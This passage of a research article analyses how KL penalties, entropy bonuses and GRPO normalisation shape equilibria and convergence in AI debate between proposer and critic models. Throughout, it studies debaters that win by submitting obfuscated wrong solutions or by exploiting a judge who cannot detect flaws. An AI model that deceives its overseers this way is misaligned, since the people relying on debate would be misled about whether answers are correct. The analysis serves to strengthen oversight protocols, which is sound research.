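3. Together these give KL(x*, ρ₁) + KL(y*, ρ₂) ≤ KL(x°, ρ₁) + KL(y°, ρ₂).

At every τ, the penalised equilibrium is therefore at least as close to the reference models as any unpenalised equilibrium. As τ goes to zero, so does the most either debater could gain in the unpenalised game by switching policy. The limit is therefore an unpenalised equilibrium, and it must be the one closest to the reference models. Because equilibria of a zero-sum game are interchangeable, each debater ends up at the equilibrium policy nearest its own reference model.

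*Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026) traces the same principle to linear programming and optimal transport, where an entropy term also selects the most random of several optimal solutions as its weight shrinks to zero. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (2026) extends the principle to other reference policies and to games with several turns, weighting the divergence at each decision by how often play reaches that decision. Some algorithms periodically reset the reference policy to the current one, which makes the endpoint harder to predict. *The Curvature Shadow* (2026) discusses a conjecture that one such algorithm, R-NaD, reaches the most random equilibrium when it starts from a uniform policy.

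The equilibrium nearest the reference model need not be honest. Suppose the judge can't tell a correct solution from an obfuscated one, meaning a wrong solution whose flaw nobody can find. Both win equally often, and any mixture of them is an equilibrium policy. If the reference model writes correct solutions 5% of the time, obfuscated ones 45% and easily refuted ones 50%, then as the penalty shrinks to zero, the proposer drops only the easily refuted ones and ends up giving correct solutions 10% of the time and obfuscated ones 90%.

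If the correct solution wins slightly more often, by 0.01, the proposer becomes completely honest as τ approaches 0, but it gets close only when τ is well below 0.01. It submits correct solutions about 23% of the time at τ = 0.01 and about 94% at τ = 0.002.

Crediting the critic's penalty to the proposer changes how the proposer chooses between solutions that win equally often, even as τ vanishes. Suppose the proposer's reference model writes correct and obfuscated solutions equally often, and both win half the time against the critic's best reply. The critic's reference model would write the best reply to a correct solution half the time, but the best reply to an obfuscated one only 1% of the time. In ordinary training, the proposer submits each kind of solution equally often. With the credit, it also gains from forcing replies that the critic's reference model rarely writes. That gain shrinks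 in proportion to τ, but the proposer's choice depends on the gain divided by τ, which doesn't shrink, so it submits obfuscated solutions 98% of the time.

A penalised policy cannot produce a text to which its reference model gives zero probability. For a single model, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that as the penalty vanishes, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward texts among those the reference model supports. A penalised policy also never rules out a text that its reference model might write. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as a safeguard for variety, but it also means that a penalised debater is never perfectly honest if its reference model is sometimes dishonest. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games via Entropy-Regularized Policy Approximation* (2020) shows that both players return to their reference policies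 as the penalty grows without limit.

Real models may not follow these limits when τ is very small. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model rewarded for any valid output. Ideally, a small penalty would leave it with the reference model's distribution over valid outputs. That distribution can be hard for a network to represent, while always writing the same valid output is easy, so the paper predicts training will drift towards a few outputs. If a correct and an obfuscated solution tied, such a debater might settle on either one instead of keeping the reference model's 10:90 split.

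### How much error can a proof of honesty tolerate?

Whether a given drift matters depends on the argument for why debate produces honest answers. The most detailed test case is prover-estimator debate, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two big primes. The debater splits the possible factors into ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters can learn from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but neither can find a factor, so the honest debater can't say which claim is false.

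The new protocol doesn't ask it to:

1. The prover gives a yes-or-no answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. The prover gains if the new probabilities contradict the old one in the direction it named, and loses if they contradict it in the other direction.
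5. The prover picks a subclaim and the process repeats. At the last level, human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

In the prime number example, the estimator can give every range the same small chance of containing a factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't reliably find a probability that is far off.

This works only for arguments whose conclusions aren't overturned by tiny errors in their subclaims. An argument has stability constant S if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most e, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most S·e. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues write ρ for this constant.) Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most do. The conclusion fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so S = 4. An argument with ten steps that must all hold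 has S = 10. The 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original definition of stability.

In a debate with d levels of subclaims, an honest prover with a stable argument can secure an average payoff of at least 1/S^(d+1), on a scale from −1 to 1. The estimator can limit any prover's average payoff to about that amount times the fraction of questions the prover answers correctly. The payoff difference between honesty and dishonesty is therefore small, and it shrinks with every added level. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly in every approximate equilibrium where neither side can gain as much as ε/S^(d+1) by switching policies. They use a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a policy first and the estimator responds, because they construct the estimator's policy by repeatedly querying the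 prover's.

Setting ε = 0.01 guarantees that more than 95% of answers are correct. The last column of this table gives the largest τ at which τ log(1/ρ(E)) stays within the permitted error, for a policy that the reference model follows once in 10,000 debates:

| Stability constant (S) | Levels (d) | Honest prover's guaranteed payoff | Permitted equilibrium error | Largest τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
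| 2 | 3 | 0.0625 | 0.0006 | 0.00007 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.0039 | 0.00004 | 0.000004 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.0002 | 0.000002 | 0.0000003 |

At τ = 0.01 the bound on drift is 0.09, about 150 times the permitted error in the first row and over 2,000 times that in the second. The theorem then can't establish whether the prover is honest. Multiplying all the payoffs by S^(d+1) without changing τ would help, but this is equivalent to weakening the penalty, since only the ratio of the payoffs to τ matters.

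Even without penalties, the theorem requires the prover to have a stable argument that it can fully support on all but a fraction ε/S^(d+1) of questions, which is about 1 in 25,600 in the second row. The theorem also covers only deterministic policies. A debater with a KL penalty always randomises, so the theorem would need to be extended to apply to it.

If the extension holds, the proof needs much less than a full equilibrium. It uses just two possible changes of policy: the prover becoming honest, and the estimator switching to probabilities that the prover can't tell from the truth. The penalties therefore add at most

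S^(d+1) · τ · (KL of the honest prover's policy + KL of that estimator's policy)

to the fraction of wrong answers. Only these two policies need to be reasonably likely under the reference models.

The true limit on τ may also be far less strict, because the probability of playing a rare honest policy rises sharply once its margin is large enough. If honesty earned the full 0.0039 more than dishonesty on every question in the second row, a policy with reference probability 0.0001 would reach 95% honest play at τ ≈ 0.0003, about 75 times the limit in the table. But the theorem limits the dishonest prover's payoff only on average over questions, so dishonesty could earn more on some of them, and the margin may not hold on every question.

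Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest using the prover's average payoff to check whether training has worked. Since a good estimator holds a dishonest prover to a low payoff, a high payoff is evidence of correct answers. With S = 2 and d = 3, an average payoff of 0.06 implies at least 95% accuracy if the estimator plays its best response. If a KL penalty leaves the estimator 0.01 short of its best response, the same payoff guarantees only 79% accuracy. A penalty on the prover doesn't weaken this check, because the inference depends only on how well the estimator responds.

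## What happens when the two debaters are constrained unequally?

Tightening the penalty on one debater changes how both behave and can make the other less honest. In the earlier game between a proposer and a critic, raising only the critic's penalty strength from 0.1 to 1 lowers the share of correct solutions from 54% to 23%, while raising only the proposer's lowers it to 51%.

### Tightening one penalty at a time

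As before, x is the share of solutions that are correct (50% in the reference model) and y is the share of critiques that are careful checks (5% in the reference model). With separate penalty strengths, the equilibrium satisfies

logit x = logit 0.5 + (y − 0.2)/τ₁

logit y = logit 0.05 + (0.7 − x)/τ₂.

At τ₂ = 1 the critic barely responds to its incentives. Even if every solution were flawed, it would carefully check only about 10% of them. Correct solutions have the advantage only when the critic checks more than 20% of the time, so the proposer, still at τ₁ = 0.1, shifts towards flawed ones. The two settle at x = 0.228 and y = 0.078. At these values, the critic's log odds are −2.944 (its reference log odds) + (0.7 − 0.228) = −2.472, which gives 7.8%. The proposer's log odds are (0.078 − 0.2)/0.1 = −1.22, which gives 22.8%.

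At τ₁ = 1, the proposer barely responds to the critic. Its share of correct solutions stays between 45% and 69% whatever the critic does. The equilibrium is x = 0.513 and y = 0.254.

| Proposer's τ | Critic's τ | Correct solutions | Careful checks | Proposer's win rate | Debates in which a flawed solution wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 54% | 21% | 0.66 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 23% | 8% | 0.72 | 58% |
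| 1 | 0.1 | 51% | 25% | 0.65 | 30% |
| 1 | 1 | 47% | 6% | 0.69 | 40% |

Tightening the penalties on both debaters does less damage than tightening only the critic's, because a constrained proposer can't fully exploit a critic that rarely checks.

### Why the critic's penalty matters more here

If only the proposer has a penalty, correct solutions stay at 70%, their share in the unpenalised game, for any τ₁ up to about 0.94. This is because the critic mixes its two options only when they win equally often, which requires x = 0.7. The proposer's penalty instead makes the critic check carefully more often, 28% of the time at τ₁ = 0.1.

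If only the critic has a penalty, the proposer mixes only when the critic checks with probability y = 0.2. With a critic penalty of τ₂ = 0.1, the critic checks that often only if the share of correct solutions falls to 54%. The critic's penalty therefore accounts for nearly all of the drop from 70% to 54% when both debaters have penalties of 0.1. Once τ₂ passes about 0.45, an unpenalised proposer submits no correct solutions.

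Whether this pattern reverses depends on how often the critic's reference model checks. A very strong penalty makes a debater behave like its reference model. With such a penalty on the proposer, the proposer submits correct solutions at its reference rate. With the penalty on the critic instead, the proposer submits correct solutions less often than that if the critic checks less than 20% of the time, and more often if the critic checks more than 20%. Penalizing the critic very strongly is therefore worse for honesty than penalizing the proposer very strongly exactly when the critic's reference model checks less than 20% of the time.

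Suppose the critic's reference model checks carefully half the time. With τ = 0.1 for both debaters, 77% of solutions are correct. Raising the critic's τ to 1 increases that to 92%, because the critic keeps checking even when most solutions are correct. Raising the proposer's τ instead reduces it to 62%.

The 20% threshold depends on the judge. In this game, a generic attack defeats a correct solution 40% of the time. If it succeeded only 22% of the time, correct solutions would have the advantage whenever the critic checked more than 2.4% of the time. Raising either debater's τ to 1 would then reduce the share of correct solutions from 72% to about 57% or 58%.

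### The game stays strategically zero-sum

The game is still zero-sum in structure when the penalty strengths are unequal, because the earlier proof allowed τ₁ and τ₂ to differ. For entropy bonuses, *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021) proves that there is a single quantal response equilibrium whenever every player's temperature is positive, even if the temperatures differ. The result covers weighted zero-sum games, in which the rewards sum to zero after each player's reward is multiplied by a positive constant, so one debater's reward can also be on a larger scale than the other's.

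If only one debater has a KL penalty, the earlier uniqueness argument applies only to that debater's policy. The other debater may have several equilibrium policies.

*The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000) examines how people play asymmetric games that, like this one, have a single equilibrium in which both players randomise. The logit model predicts that scaling up all the payoffs will change behaviour, but the paper found little support for this. The model fit significantly better when it allowed for differences between players. A developer sets τ directly, so the effect of scaling payoffs should be more predictable for trained debaters than for people.

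### One reference model, two jobs

Debaters usually start from the same model, and that model may be better at proposing than at criticising. In this game, the earlier log(1/p) formula, where p is the reference model's probability, gives log 2 = 0.69 nats for always submitting correct solutions and log 20 = 3.00 nats for always checking carefully. At τ = 0.1 the penalties are 0.07 and 0.30, so with the same coefficient and starting model, the critic's penalty for careful work is over four times the proposer's. Lowering the critic's τ to 0.023 would make the two penalties equal and raise the share of correct solutions from 54% to 66%.

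A critic can also be good at recognising errors but bad at explaining them persuasively. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on frozen solutions using the true answers. It learned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict, perhaps because the judge was noisy or hard to persuade. If the starting model rarely explains errors persuasively, a KL penalty discourages the critic from learning to do so.

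The same penalty can also serve different purposes in the two roles. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) train one model both to write instructions that are hard to follow and to follow them. Both roles have the same KL coefficient and reference model. The penalty keeps the instruction writer from producing meaningless text, which would be an easy way to make the other role fail.

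### Long turns and word limits

A KL penalty summed over tokens tends to be larger for longer turns. If both debaters drift from the reference model by 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token solution accumulates 10 nats and a 150-token critique only 1.5. At τ = 0.01, the penalties are 0.10 and 0.015. The larger penalty doesn't necessarily leave the proposer less free to be honest. If its main choice is between two methods, and the reference model picks the sound one 10% of the time, always choosing the sound one adds 2.3 nats regardless of the solution's length.

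The opposite problem arises if the training code averages the divergence over tokens but doesn't divide the verdict reward by length. Each nat of divergence is then weighted by 1/150 in a 150-token critique and by 1/1,000 in a 1,000-token solution, so the critic's effective τ is almost seven times the proposer's.

A word limit constrains the debaters unequally when it applies to only some turns. In Kenton and colleagues' two-turn debates, only the critic has a word limit. Suppose that in the proposer-critic game, a careful check runs 50 words over the limit and each extra word is penalized by 0.002, for a total penalty of 0.1. At τ = 0.1, this penalty divides the critic's odds of checking carefully by e, about 2.7. The effect is the same as if the critic's reference model checked carefully only 1.9% of the time. The share of correct solutions falls from 54% to 46%.

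### How GRPO changes the penalty

Training software can also make the penalties unequal when the developer has set a single coefficient. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now a common training method. It samples a group of answers to one question (64 in that work) and measures each reward r against the group's average μ and standard deviation σ. The KL penalty is separate from this normalised reward. Ignoring the limits on how far one update can go, the objective is

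average of (r − μ)/σ − β KL(π, ρ).

The update treats μ and σ as constants because they come from answers already sampled. Multiplying the objective by σ therefore doesn't change which policy is best:

average of r − μ − βσ KL(π, ρ).

The effective penalty strength is τ = βσ. If a debater wins with probability p and otherwise loses, then σ = √[p(1 − p)]. With DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04, τ is 0.02 at a 50% win rate and about 0.009 at 5% or 95%.

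Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reaches the same result for a model that gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In each round of his idealised GRPO, the model's odds of success equal the reference model's odds multiplied by

exp(1/(β √[p(1 − p) + ε])),

where p is the previous round's success rate and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Apart from ε, the denominator is βσ. The effective penalty therefore keeps changing as the success rate does, even though β stays fixed.

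The effective coefficient is still βσ under two other details of the DeepSeekMath formula, though the second changes the best response. First, the formula averages both the reward and the penalty over the tokens in each answer, which leaves their ratio unchanged. Second, it estimates the divergence at each token by ρ/π − log(ρ/π) − 1. The average of this estimate is KL(π, ρ), but when the tokens come from the current model, the average of its gradient is the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(ρ, π). The best response therefore no longer has exactly the exponential form used in the proposer-critic game.

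Dividing by σ removes one source of inequality, the scale of the rewards. If one debater receives +1 or −1 and the other receives 1 or 0, the gap between the first debater's rewards is doubled, but its σ doubles too, and the difference cancels.

### When the two roles have different groups

If the software samples complete debates and computes σ separately for each role on the same question, the two debaters have the same σ. This is because the critic's reward is 1 minus the proposer's, and subtracting a set of rewards from 1 doesn't change their spread. So when one debater wins nearly every time, the penalty weakens for both.

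But that kind of grouping compares critiques of different solutions. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026) argues that GRPO's comparisons are ill-defined for any agent whose input depends on what an earlier agent wrote. Kenton and colleagues avoid the problem by sampling several critiques of the same solution when they train the critic, and several solutions when they train the proposer. In GRPO, sampling this way would give the roles different penalties, but Kenton and colleagues use a proprietary algorithm and don't say whether it divides by σ.

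Suppose half the proposer's solutions to a question win, while the critiques in the critic's group all address one weak solution that survives 5% of the time. At β = 0.04, the effective τ is 0.02 for the proposer and about 0.009 for the critic. Suppose also that each debater has an argument that its reference model would write once in 10,000 attempts and that wins 10 percentage points more often than the alternatives. The proposer's best response would use its argument 1.5% of the time, and the critic's would use its argument about 91% of the time.

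Dividing by σ separately for each solution can also change the incentives. In the proposer-critic game, a careful check raises the critic's reward by 0.7 when the solution is flawed and lowers it by 0.3 when the solution is correct. Suppose the reward is the average of eight independent judge votes and the critic checks 20% of the time. The standard deviation is then about 0.31 among critiques of a flawed solution and 0.20 among critiques of a correct one. After division, the gain is 2.25 and the loss is 1.49, so the gain falls from more than twice the loss to about one and a half times the loss. Training therefore stops favouring careful checks once more than 60% of solutions are correct, instead of 70%. It would settle at 60% correct solutions even without a KL penalty.

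Several existing methods avoid this by subtracting an average without dividing. *SPIRAL* (2025), which trains language models on zero-sum games, keeps a separate running average for each role because some roles have an advantage, such as moving first. Kuba and colleagues also subtract only averages. Subtracting a constant does not change τ or the relative size of the gains, so equal coefficients then mean equal penalties.

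*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) recommends dividing each agent's rewards by that agent's own standard deviation, σ. It studies cooperative teams, in which a σ shared by all agents can cause sudden large updates for agents whose rewards are unlike the rest. The method improved average accuracy over ordinary GRPO by 5.6 percentage points on mathematics and 15.2 on search. In a debate with a KL penalty, dividing by separate σs could make the effective penalties unequal. Giving each debater the coefficient β = τ/σ would correct this: for τ = 0.02, β is 0.04 at a 50% win rate and 0.092 at 5%. The *Dr. MAS* software requires agents that share a model to have identical settings, so it could not apply this correction to debaters trained by self-play on one set of weights.

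A developer could instead subtract the KL penalty from the reward before normalising it. Dividing by σ then scales both the verdict and the penalty, so τ equals β within each group. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) treats this as a mistake, because across prompts it gives the penalty more weight where success rates are close to 0 or 1. The advantage for debate is that a nat of divergence offsets the same gain in win probability in both roles.

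Merging both roles into a single output causes a different failure. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) considers a model that writes both players' strategies in one output. If GRPO scores that output once for each player within the same group, the two normalised rewards cancel exactly, and the game contributes nothing to the update. Only the KL penalty, if the loss has one, would then affect the update. The rewards don't cancel this way when the proposer and critic write separate texts.

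The size of these effects depends on β, which varies widely. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses 0.04 in its main GRPO baseline but 0.001 in an experiment on school mathematics problems. With β at 0.001 and a 50% win rate, τ is only 0.0005. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) leaves out the KL term altogether, as does the objective that *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses to train models for cooperative debate. Without a KL penalty, the debaters have no effective τ that could differ, but dividing by σ can still change the relative size of gains and losses.

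### Unequal constraints on purpose

Unequal constraints can help when one role already has an unfair advantage. For example, in a debate that ends with the critique, the proposer can't answer a misleading attack.

To see how a word limit could help, suppose the last word makes every generic attack in the proposer-critic game 0.3 more likely to win, with no penalties on either side:

| | Critic checks carefully | Critic attacks generically |
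|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Flawed solution | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A careful check now improves the critic's chance of winning by only 0.4 − x, so the share of correct solutions falls from 70% to 40%. If generic attacks tend to run long, a word penalty can offset their advantage. At 0.003 per word, an attack that runs 100 words over the limit loses 0.3, which restores the share of correct solutions to 70%. If careful checks ran long instead, the same penalty would reduce the share to 10%. A stronger KL penalty on the critic would be a poor substitute for the word penalty, because the critic's reference model already favours generic attacks.

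The win rate is a poor guide for setting the penalty. As the penalty on generic attacks rises from 0 to 0.6, correct solutions rise from 40% to 100%, but the proposer's win rate stays at 42% because the critic keeps checking 20% of the time. Above 0.6, the critic always checks carefully and the proposer's win rate jumps to 90%. A developer who tuned the penalty for a 50% win rate would see no progress while honesty improved, and might reject the fully honest outcome as unbalanced.

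## Do these penalties help training settle, and can they then be removed?

A KL penalty or entropy bonus helps training settle. Two debaters that learn from each other can otherwise cycle between strategies, but adding either term to each debater's objective makes them converge to a single equilibrium, as long as each debater's term depends only on its own policy and the updates are small enough. A developer can then reach the unpenalised equilibrium by lowering the penalty strength τ, or by repeatedly replacing the reference model with the current model. Both methods also remove a restraint that kept the debaters from exploiting the judge.

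### Going round in circles

Take the proposer-critic game again, whose unpenalised equilibrium has 70% correct solutions and 20% careful checks. Suppose both debaters learn by multiplicative weights: after each round, a debater multiplies the probability of each option by exp(η × that option's win probability) and rescales. Here η is the step size. With x for the share of correct solutions and y for the share of careful checks, the updates are

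logit x ← logit x + η (y − 0.2)

logit y ← logit y + η (0.7 − x).

Suppose training starts at the reference models, with x = 0.5 and y = 0.05. The critic rarely checks, so flawed solutions become more common. Checking then becomes worthwhile, and the critic does it more often. Once it checks more than 20% of the time, the proposer moves back to correct solutions. Once more than 70% of solutions are correct, checking is no longer worthwhile, so the critic returns to generic attacks and flawed solutions spread again. With very small steps, this cycle continues indefinitely, with the share of correct solutions moving between 37% and 93% and the rate of careful checks between 3% and 52%. With larger steps, the swings widen. At η = 1, a small deviation from equilibrium grows by about 77% with each cycle of 35 updates.

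To see why small steps give a closed loop, let D be the KL divergence of the current policies from the equilibrium ones, added over the two debaters. As the debaters learn, D changes at the rate

(x − 0.7)(y − 0.2) + (y − 0.2)(0.7 − x) = 0.

Any progress one debater makes toward equilibrium is exactly offset by the other's movement away from it. Perolat and colleagues prove that a family of learning rules containing this one keeps returning near its starting point in zero-sum games with hidden information, if the equilibrium gives every option some probability. When the equilibrium is deterministic, the same rules can converge without a penalty, so a debate in which the true answer beats every alternative doesn't need one to settle. Without a penalty, training may not settle in debates where the debaters have to randomise, as they do here.

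### The average and the last model

Even when the policies don't settle, their averages over a full loop are fixed. The proposer's log odds return to their starting value after a full loop. Their total change is η times the sum of y − 0.2 over the loop, so y must average exactly 0.2. By the same argument, x averages 0.7.

But a developer deploys one model, and playing the average policy would require storing every checkpoint and picking one at random at the start of each debate. Averaging the networks' weights need not give the average policy, and Cen and colleagues describe averaging large models as infeasible. If training stopped at the worst point of the loop, the deployed proposer would submit correct solutions 37% of the time, and a critic that always checked could cut its win rate from 66% to 40%. Theorists therefore look for last-iterate convergence, meaning that the final policy itself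 approaches equilibrium.

### From a loop to a spiral

Now add a KL penalty of strength τ to each debater. The proposer's log odds change at the rate

(y − 0.2) − τ (logit x − logit ρ₁),

where ρ₁ is the reference model's share of correct solutions, and the critic's rate gains a similar term. Measure D from the penalised equilibrium (x*, y*) instead. The terms from the judge's verdict cancel as before, which leaves

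rate of change of D = −τ [KL(x, x*) + KL(x*, x) + KL(y, y*) + KL(y*, y)] ≤ −τD.

D now shrinks at least exponentially. An entropy bonus has the same effect.

Sokota and colleagues study a practical version called magnetic mirror descent. In each round, a debater with current policy π_t moves to the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) q(a) − τ KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t),

where q(a) is option a's win probability against the opponent's current policy. The solution is

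π_{t+1}(a) ∝ [π_t(a) ρ(a)^(ητ) exp(η q(a))]^(1/(1+ητ)).

The penalty for leaving ρ, which Sokota and colleagues call the magnet, determines where learning ends. If π_{t+1} equals π_t, the step size drops out and the formula reduces to π(a) ∝ ρ(a) exp(q(a)/τ), the penalised best response. The penalty for leaving π_t only limits how far one update can go. Without the term in ρ, the formula is multiplicative weights. Standard algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) also limit their updates, by clipping, but this alone doesn't stop cycling.

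In the proposer-critic game with τ = 0.1 and step size η = 1, each loop of about 31 updates cuts the policies' distance to the equilibrium by roughly 90%. With τ = 0.01 and the same step size, the penalty is too weak and the policies still spiral outwards. At this lower τ, they spiral inwards only if η is below about 0.55.

Sokota and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1 and η at most τ, each update shrinks D by a factor of at least 1 + ητ, which is called linear convergence. The limit is the quantal response equilibrium if the penalty is an entropy bonus, or its KL counterpart if the penalty uses another reference model.

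Cen and colleagues reach the entropy version faster with extragradient methods. Each debater first predicts where both policies are heading, then takes its real step against the predicted opponent. Their predictive update allows a step size of 1/(τ + 2), which hardly shrinks with τ, and reduces D by a factor of 1 − ητ each time. The guarantees compare as follows:

| Penalty strength (τ) | Updates that guarantee a hundredfold cut in D, magnetic mirror descent | Same, predictive update |
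|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 463 | 95 |
| 0.01 | about 46,000 | about 920 |
| 0.001 | about 4.6 million | about 9,200 |

These are worst-case figures. Sokota and colleagues ran both kinds of method on four payoff tables from the board game Diplomacy, and magnetic mirror descent was faster.

Cen and colleagues' result also covers unequal penalties. The smaller τ sets the guaranteed speed of convergence, and the larger one limits the step size. The guarantee no longer holds if one debater has no penalty. In the proposer-critic game, however, a single penalty still damps the loop, about half as fast as two do.

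### Penalties that depend on the opponent

The proof holds only if each debater's penalty depends on its own policy alone. Otherwise the penalties add cross terms that may not cancel, and there may be no single point to converge to. The earlier example of two debaters choosing how to frame a question had three equilibria, and the even split is unstable. If both debaters start out choosing the first frame 51% of the time, small updates take them to about 93%, and if both start at 49%, they move to about 7%. With the zero-sum credit, training converges to the even split.

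Training can settle more easily when debaters take turns. If the critic sees the solution and learns a separate reply to each one, the best reply to a solution doesn't depend on how often the proposer submits it, so the critic's replies settle first. The proposer then faces a fixed opponent and settles too, even if the two players' rewards don't sum to a constant. The same reasoning applies to longer debates, working back from the last turn, if the transcript is visible and every turn has a KL penalty. It fails when the critic can't tell which solutions are flawed, because the critic must then use the same checking policy for all of them, and training can start cycling again.

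The published theorems for games with several turns mostly cover other versions of the penalty. The Markov-game results of Cen and colleagues and of Zeng and colleagues use the zero-sum credit, as does one of Perolat and colleagues' two convergence theorems. The speed that theorem guarantees is proportional to the smallest probability with which the opponent's moves lead to any decision. If the proposer submits a particular solution in only one debate out of 10,000, the guaranteed speed may be 10,000 times lower. Perolat and colleagues' other theorem, for the separable version of the penalty, avoids this slowdown.

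Sokota and colleagues tested the uncredited form, in which each player's entropy bonus depends on the situations that both players reach. When they gradually shrank the bonus, both this form and the credited form converged in all four small games they tried, but they have no proof of convergence for either.

### Lowering the penalty

One way to recover the unpenalised equilibrium is to gradually reduce τ during training. But the penalty also provides the damping, so training slows down as τ falls, and it can become unstable if the step size doesn't fall too.

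Zeng and colleagues give a schedule for ordinary gradient updates in which τ and the step sizes shrink together. The final policy's error after k updates falls in proportion to k^(−1/3), so cutting the error tenfold takes 1,000 times as many updates. That is slow, but by their reading of the best earlier analysis without a penalty, the same reduction would take over 30 billion times as many updates, and only the average policy would improve.

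Perolat and colleagues tried a falling penalty on Leduc poker, a game with six cards. In their best run, which lowered τ from 1 to 0.05, the two players' possible gains from switching policies added up to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for an earlier method, neural fictitious self-play. Training sometimes diverged when the final τ was lower.

### Resetting the reference model

The other way is to keep τ fixed and move the reference. The debaters train until they settle, their policies become the new reference models, and the process repeats. If the policies stop changing from one round to the next, each policy equals its own reference. The penalty and its gradient are then zero, so the policies must be an equilibrium of the unpenalised game.

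Here is the proposer-critic game with τ = 0.1 throughout:

| Reference models | Correct solutions after settling | Careful checks after settling |
|---|---|---|
| Original (50% correct, 5% careful) | 54% | 21% |
| Result of stage 1 | 68% | 26% |
| Result of stage 2 | 72% | 22% |
| Result of stage 3 | 71% | 20% |
| Result of stage 4 | 70% | 19% |

The second stage gets as close to 70% as lowering τ to 0.01 would, but with ten times as much damping. Perolat and colleagues found the same advantage in Leduc poker, where resets allowed convergence even with a very large penalty. They proved that the sequence reaches an equilibrium if every equilibrium gives all options some probability, and they conjecture that this result holds more widely.

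This method is called R-NaD (Regularised Nash Dynamics). Its best-known use is DeepNash, a system for the board game Stratego, in which players hide the identity of their pieces. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained it entirely by self-play. The current policy became the next reference after a fixed number of updates, without waiting for each stage to converge, and the reward shifted smoothly from the old penalty to the new one. DeepNash won over 97% of its games against the best existing programs and 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players, which put it third on the Gravon games platform.

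DeepNash's policy also needed correcting, because its network gives every legal move a positive probability and so it occasionally made blunders it had learned to avoid almost completely. The developers removed very unlikely moves, first in a fine-tuning phase and then during play. This is safer than always choosing the most likely move, which broke the equilibrium in the earlier proposer-critic example. In a debate, though, the cut-off would have to be low enough to keep a rare but decisive objection.

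Sokota and colleagues tested a gradual version, in which the reference slowly moves toward the current policy. Each update raises the old reference to the power 0.95 and the current policy to the power 0.05, multiplies them, and rescales the result. In small games, this could converge much faster than lowering τ.

### Do specialised methods matter?

Many researchers thought that ordinary policy gradients, which make well-rewarded actions more likely, were unsuited to games with hidden information. Tests by Sokota and colleagues seemed to support this view. PPO with default settings didn't reliably become harder to exploit as training continued, while magnetic mirror descent did.

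The settings may have been the problem. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) compared seven algorithms on five games, including a version of liar's dice and hidden-move versions of noughts and crosses and Hex. The games have millions of distinct decision points but are small enough to compute exploitability exactly. For every algorithm and game, the researchers tried 50 random settings and then reran the best five with new random seeds, for 7,000 runs in all. PPO, its relative PPG and magnetic mirror descent performed about equally well. R-NaD matched them in some cases but usually did worse, and methods built on best responses or regret did no better than R-NaD.

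PPO's earlier failures were probably due in part to too little entropy. Rudolph and colleagues started all three policy-gradient methods at the entropy coefficient that had worked for magnetic mirror descent, which is higher than usual for single-agent tasks, and varied it from there. They never set it to zero, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the entropy bonus. They also caution that four of the five games are similar and that most methods were probably still improving when the runs ended after 10 million steps. Their results suggest that a familiar algorithm with a well-tuned penalty may be enough for debate.

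### Language models as players

The closest match in language-model training is *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023), which trains a preference model to read two responses to a prompt and estimate the probability that a person would prefer the first. Two policies then compete to write the preferred response. Their probabilities of being preferred sum to 1, so this is a debate in which each side submits one text simultaneously and the preference model judges.

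Such a judge can have circular preferences. In one of Munos and colleagues' examples, three groups of people each care about a different pair of responses and are indifferent between the rest. If the groups are equally large, response 1 beats response 3, 3 beats 2, and 2 beats 1, each two-thirds of the time. The only equilibrium mixes all three responses equally, and unpenalised learning circles around equilibria of this kind. An ordinary reward model can't represent these preferences because it gives each response a single score. When the groups differ slightly in size, training against those scores produces the same response every time.

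Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty, prove that the penalised game has a unique equilibrium, and give an algorithm, Nash-MD, whose last policy converges to it. The model plays against a geometric mixture of its current and initial policies, formed by multiplying powers of their probabilities and rescaling. This avoids storing past checkpoints, which take up a lot of space when models are large. The proof treats the probability of each response as a separate number. For neural networks, they use a policy-gradient approximation, which they tried on text summarisation. Their theory assumes a known preference model. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Ye and colleagues (2024) extended the KL-penalised game to a preference model that has to be learned, including from a fixed dataset.

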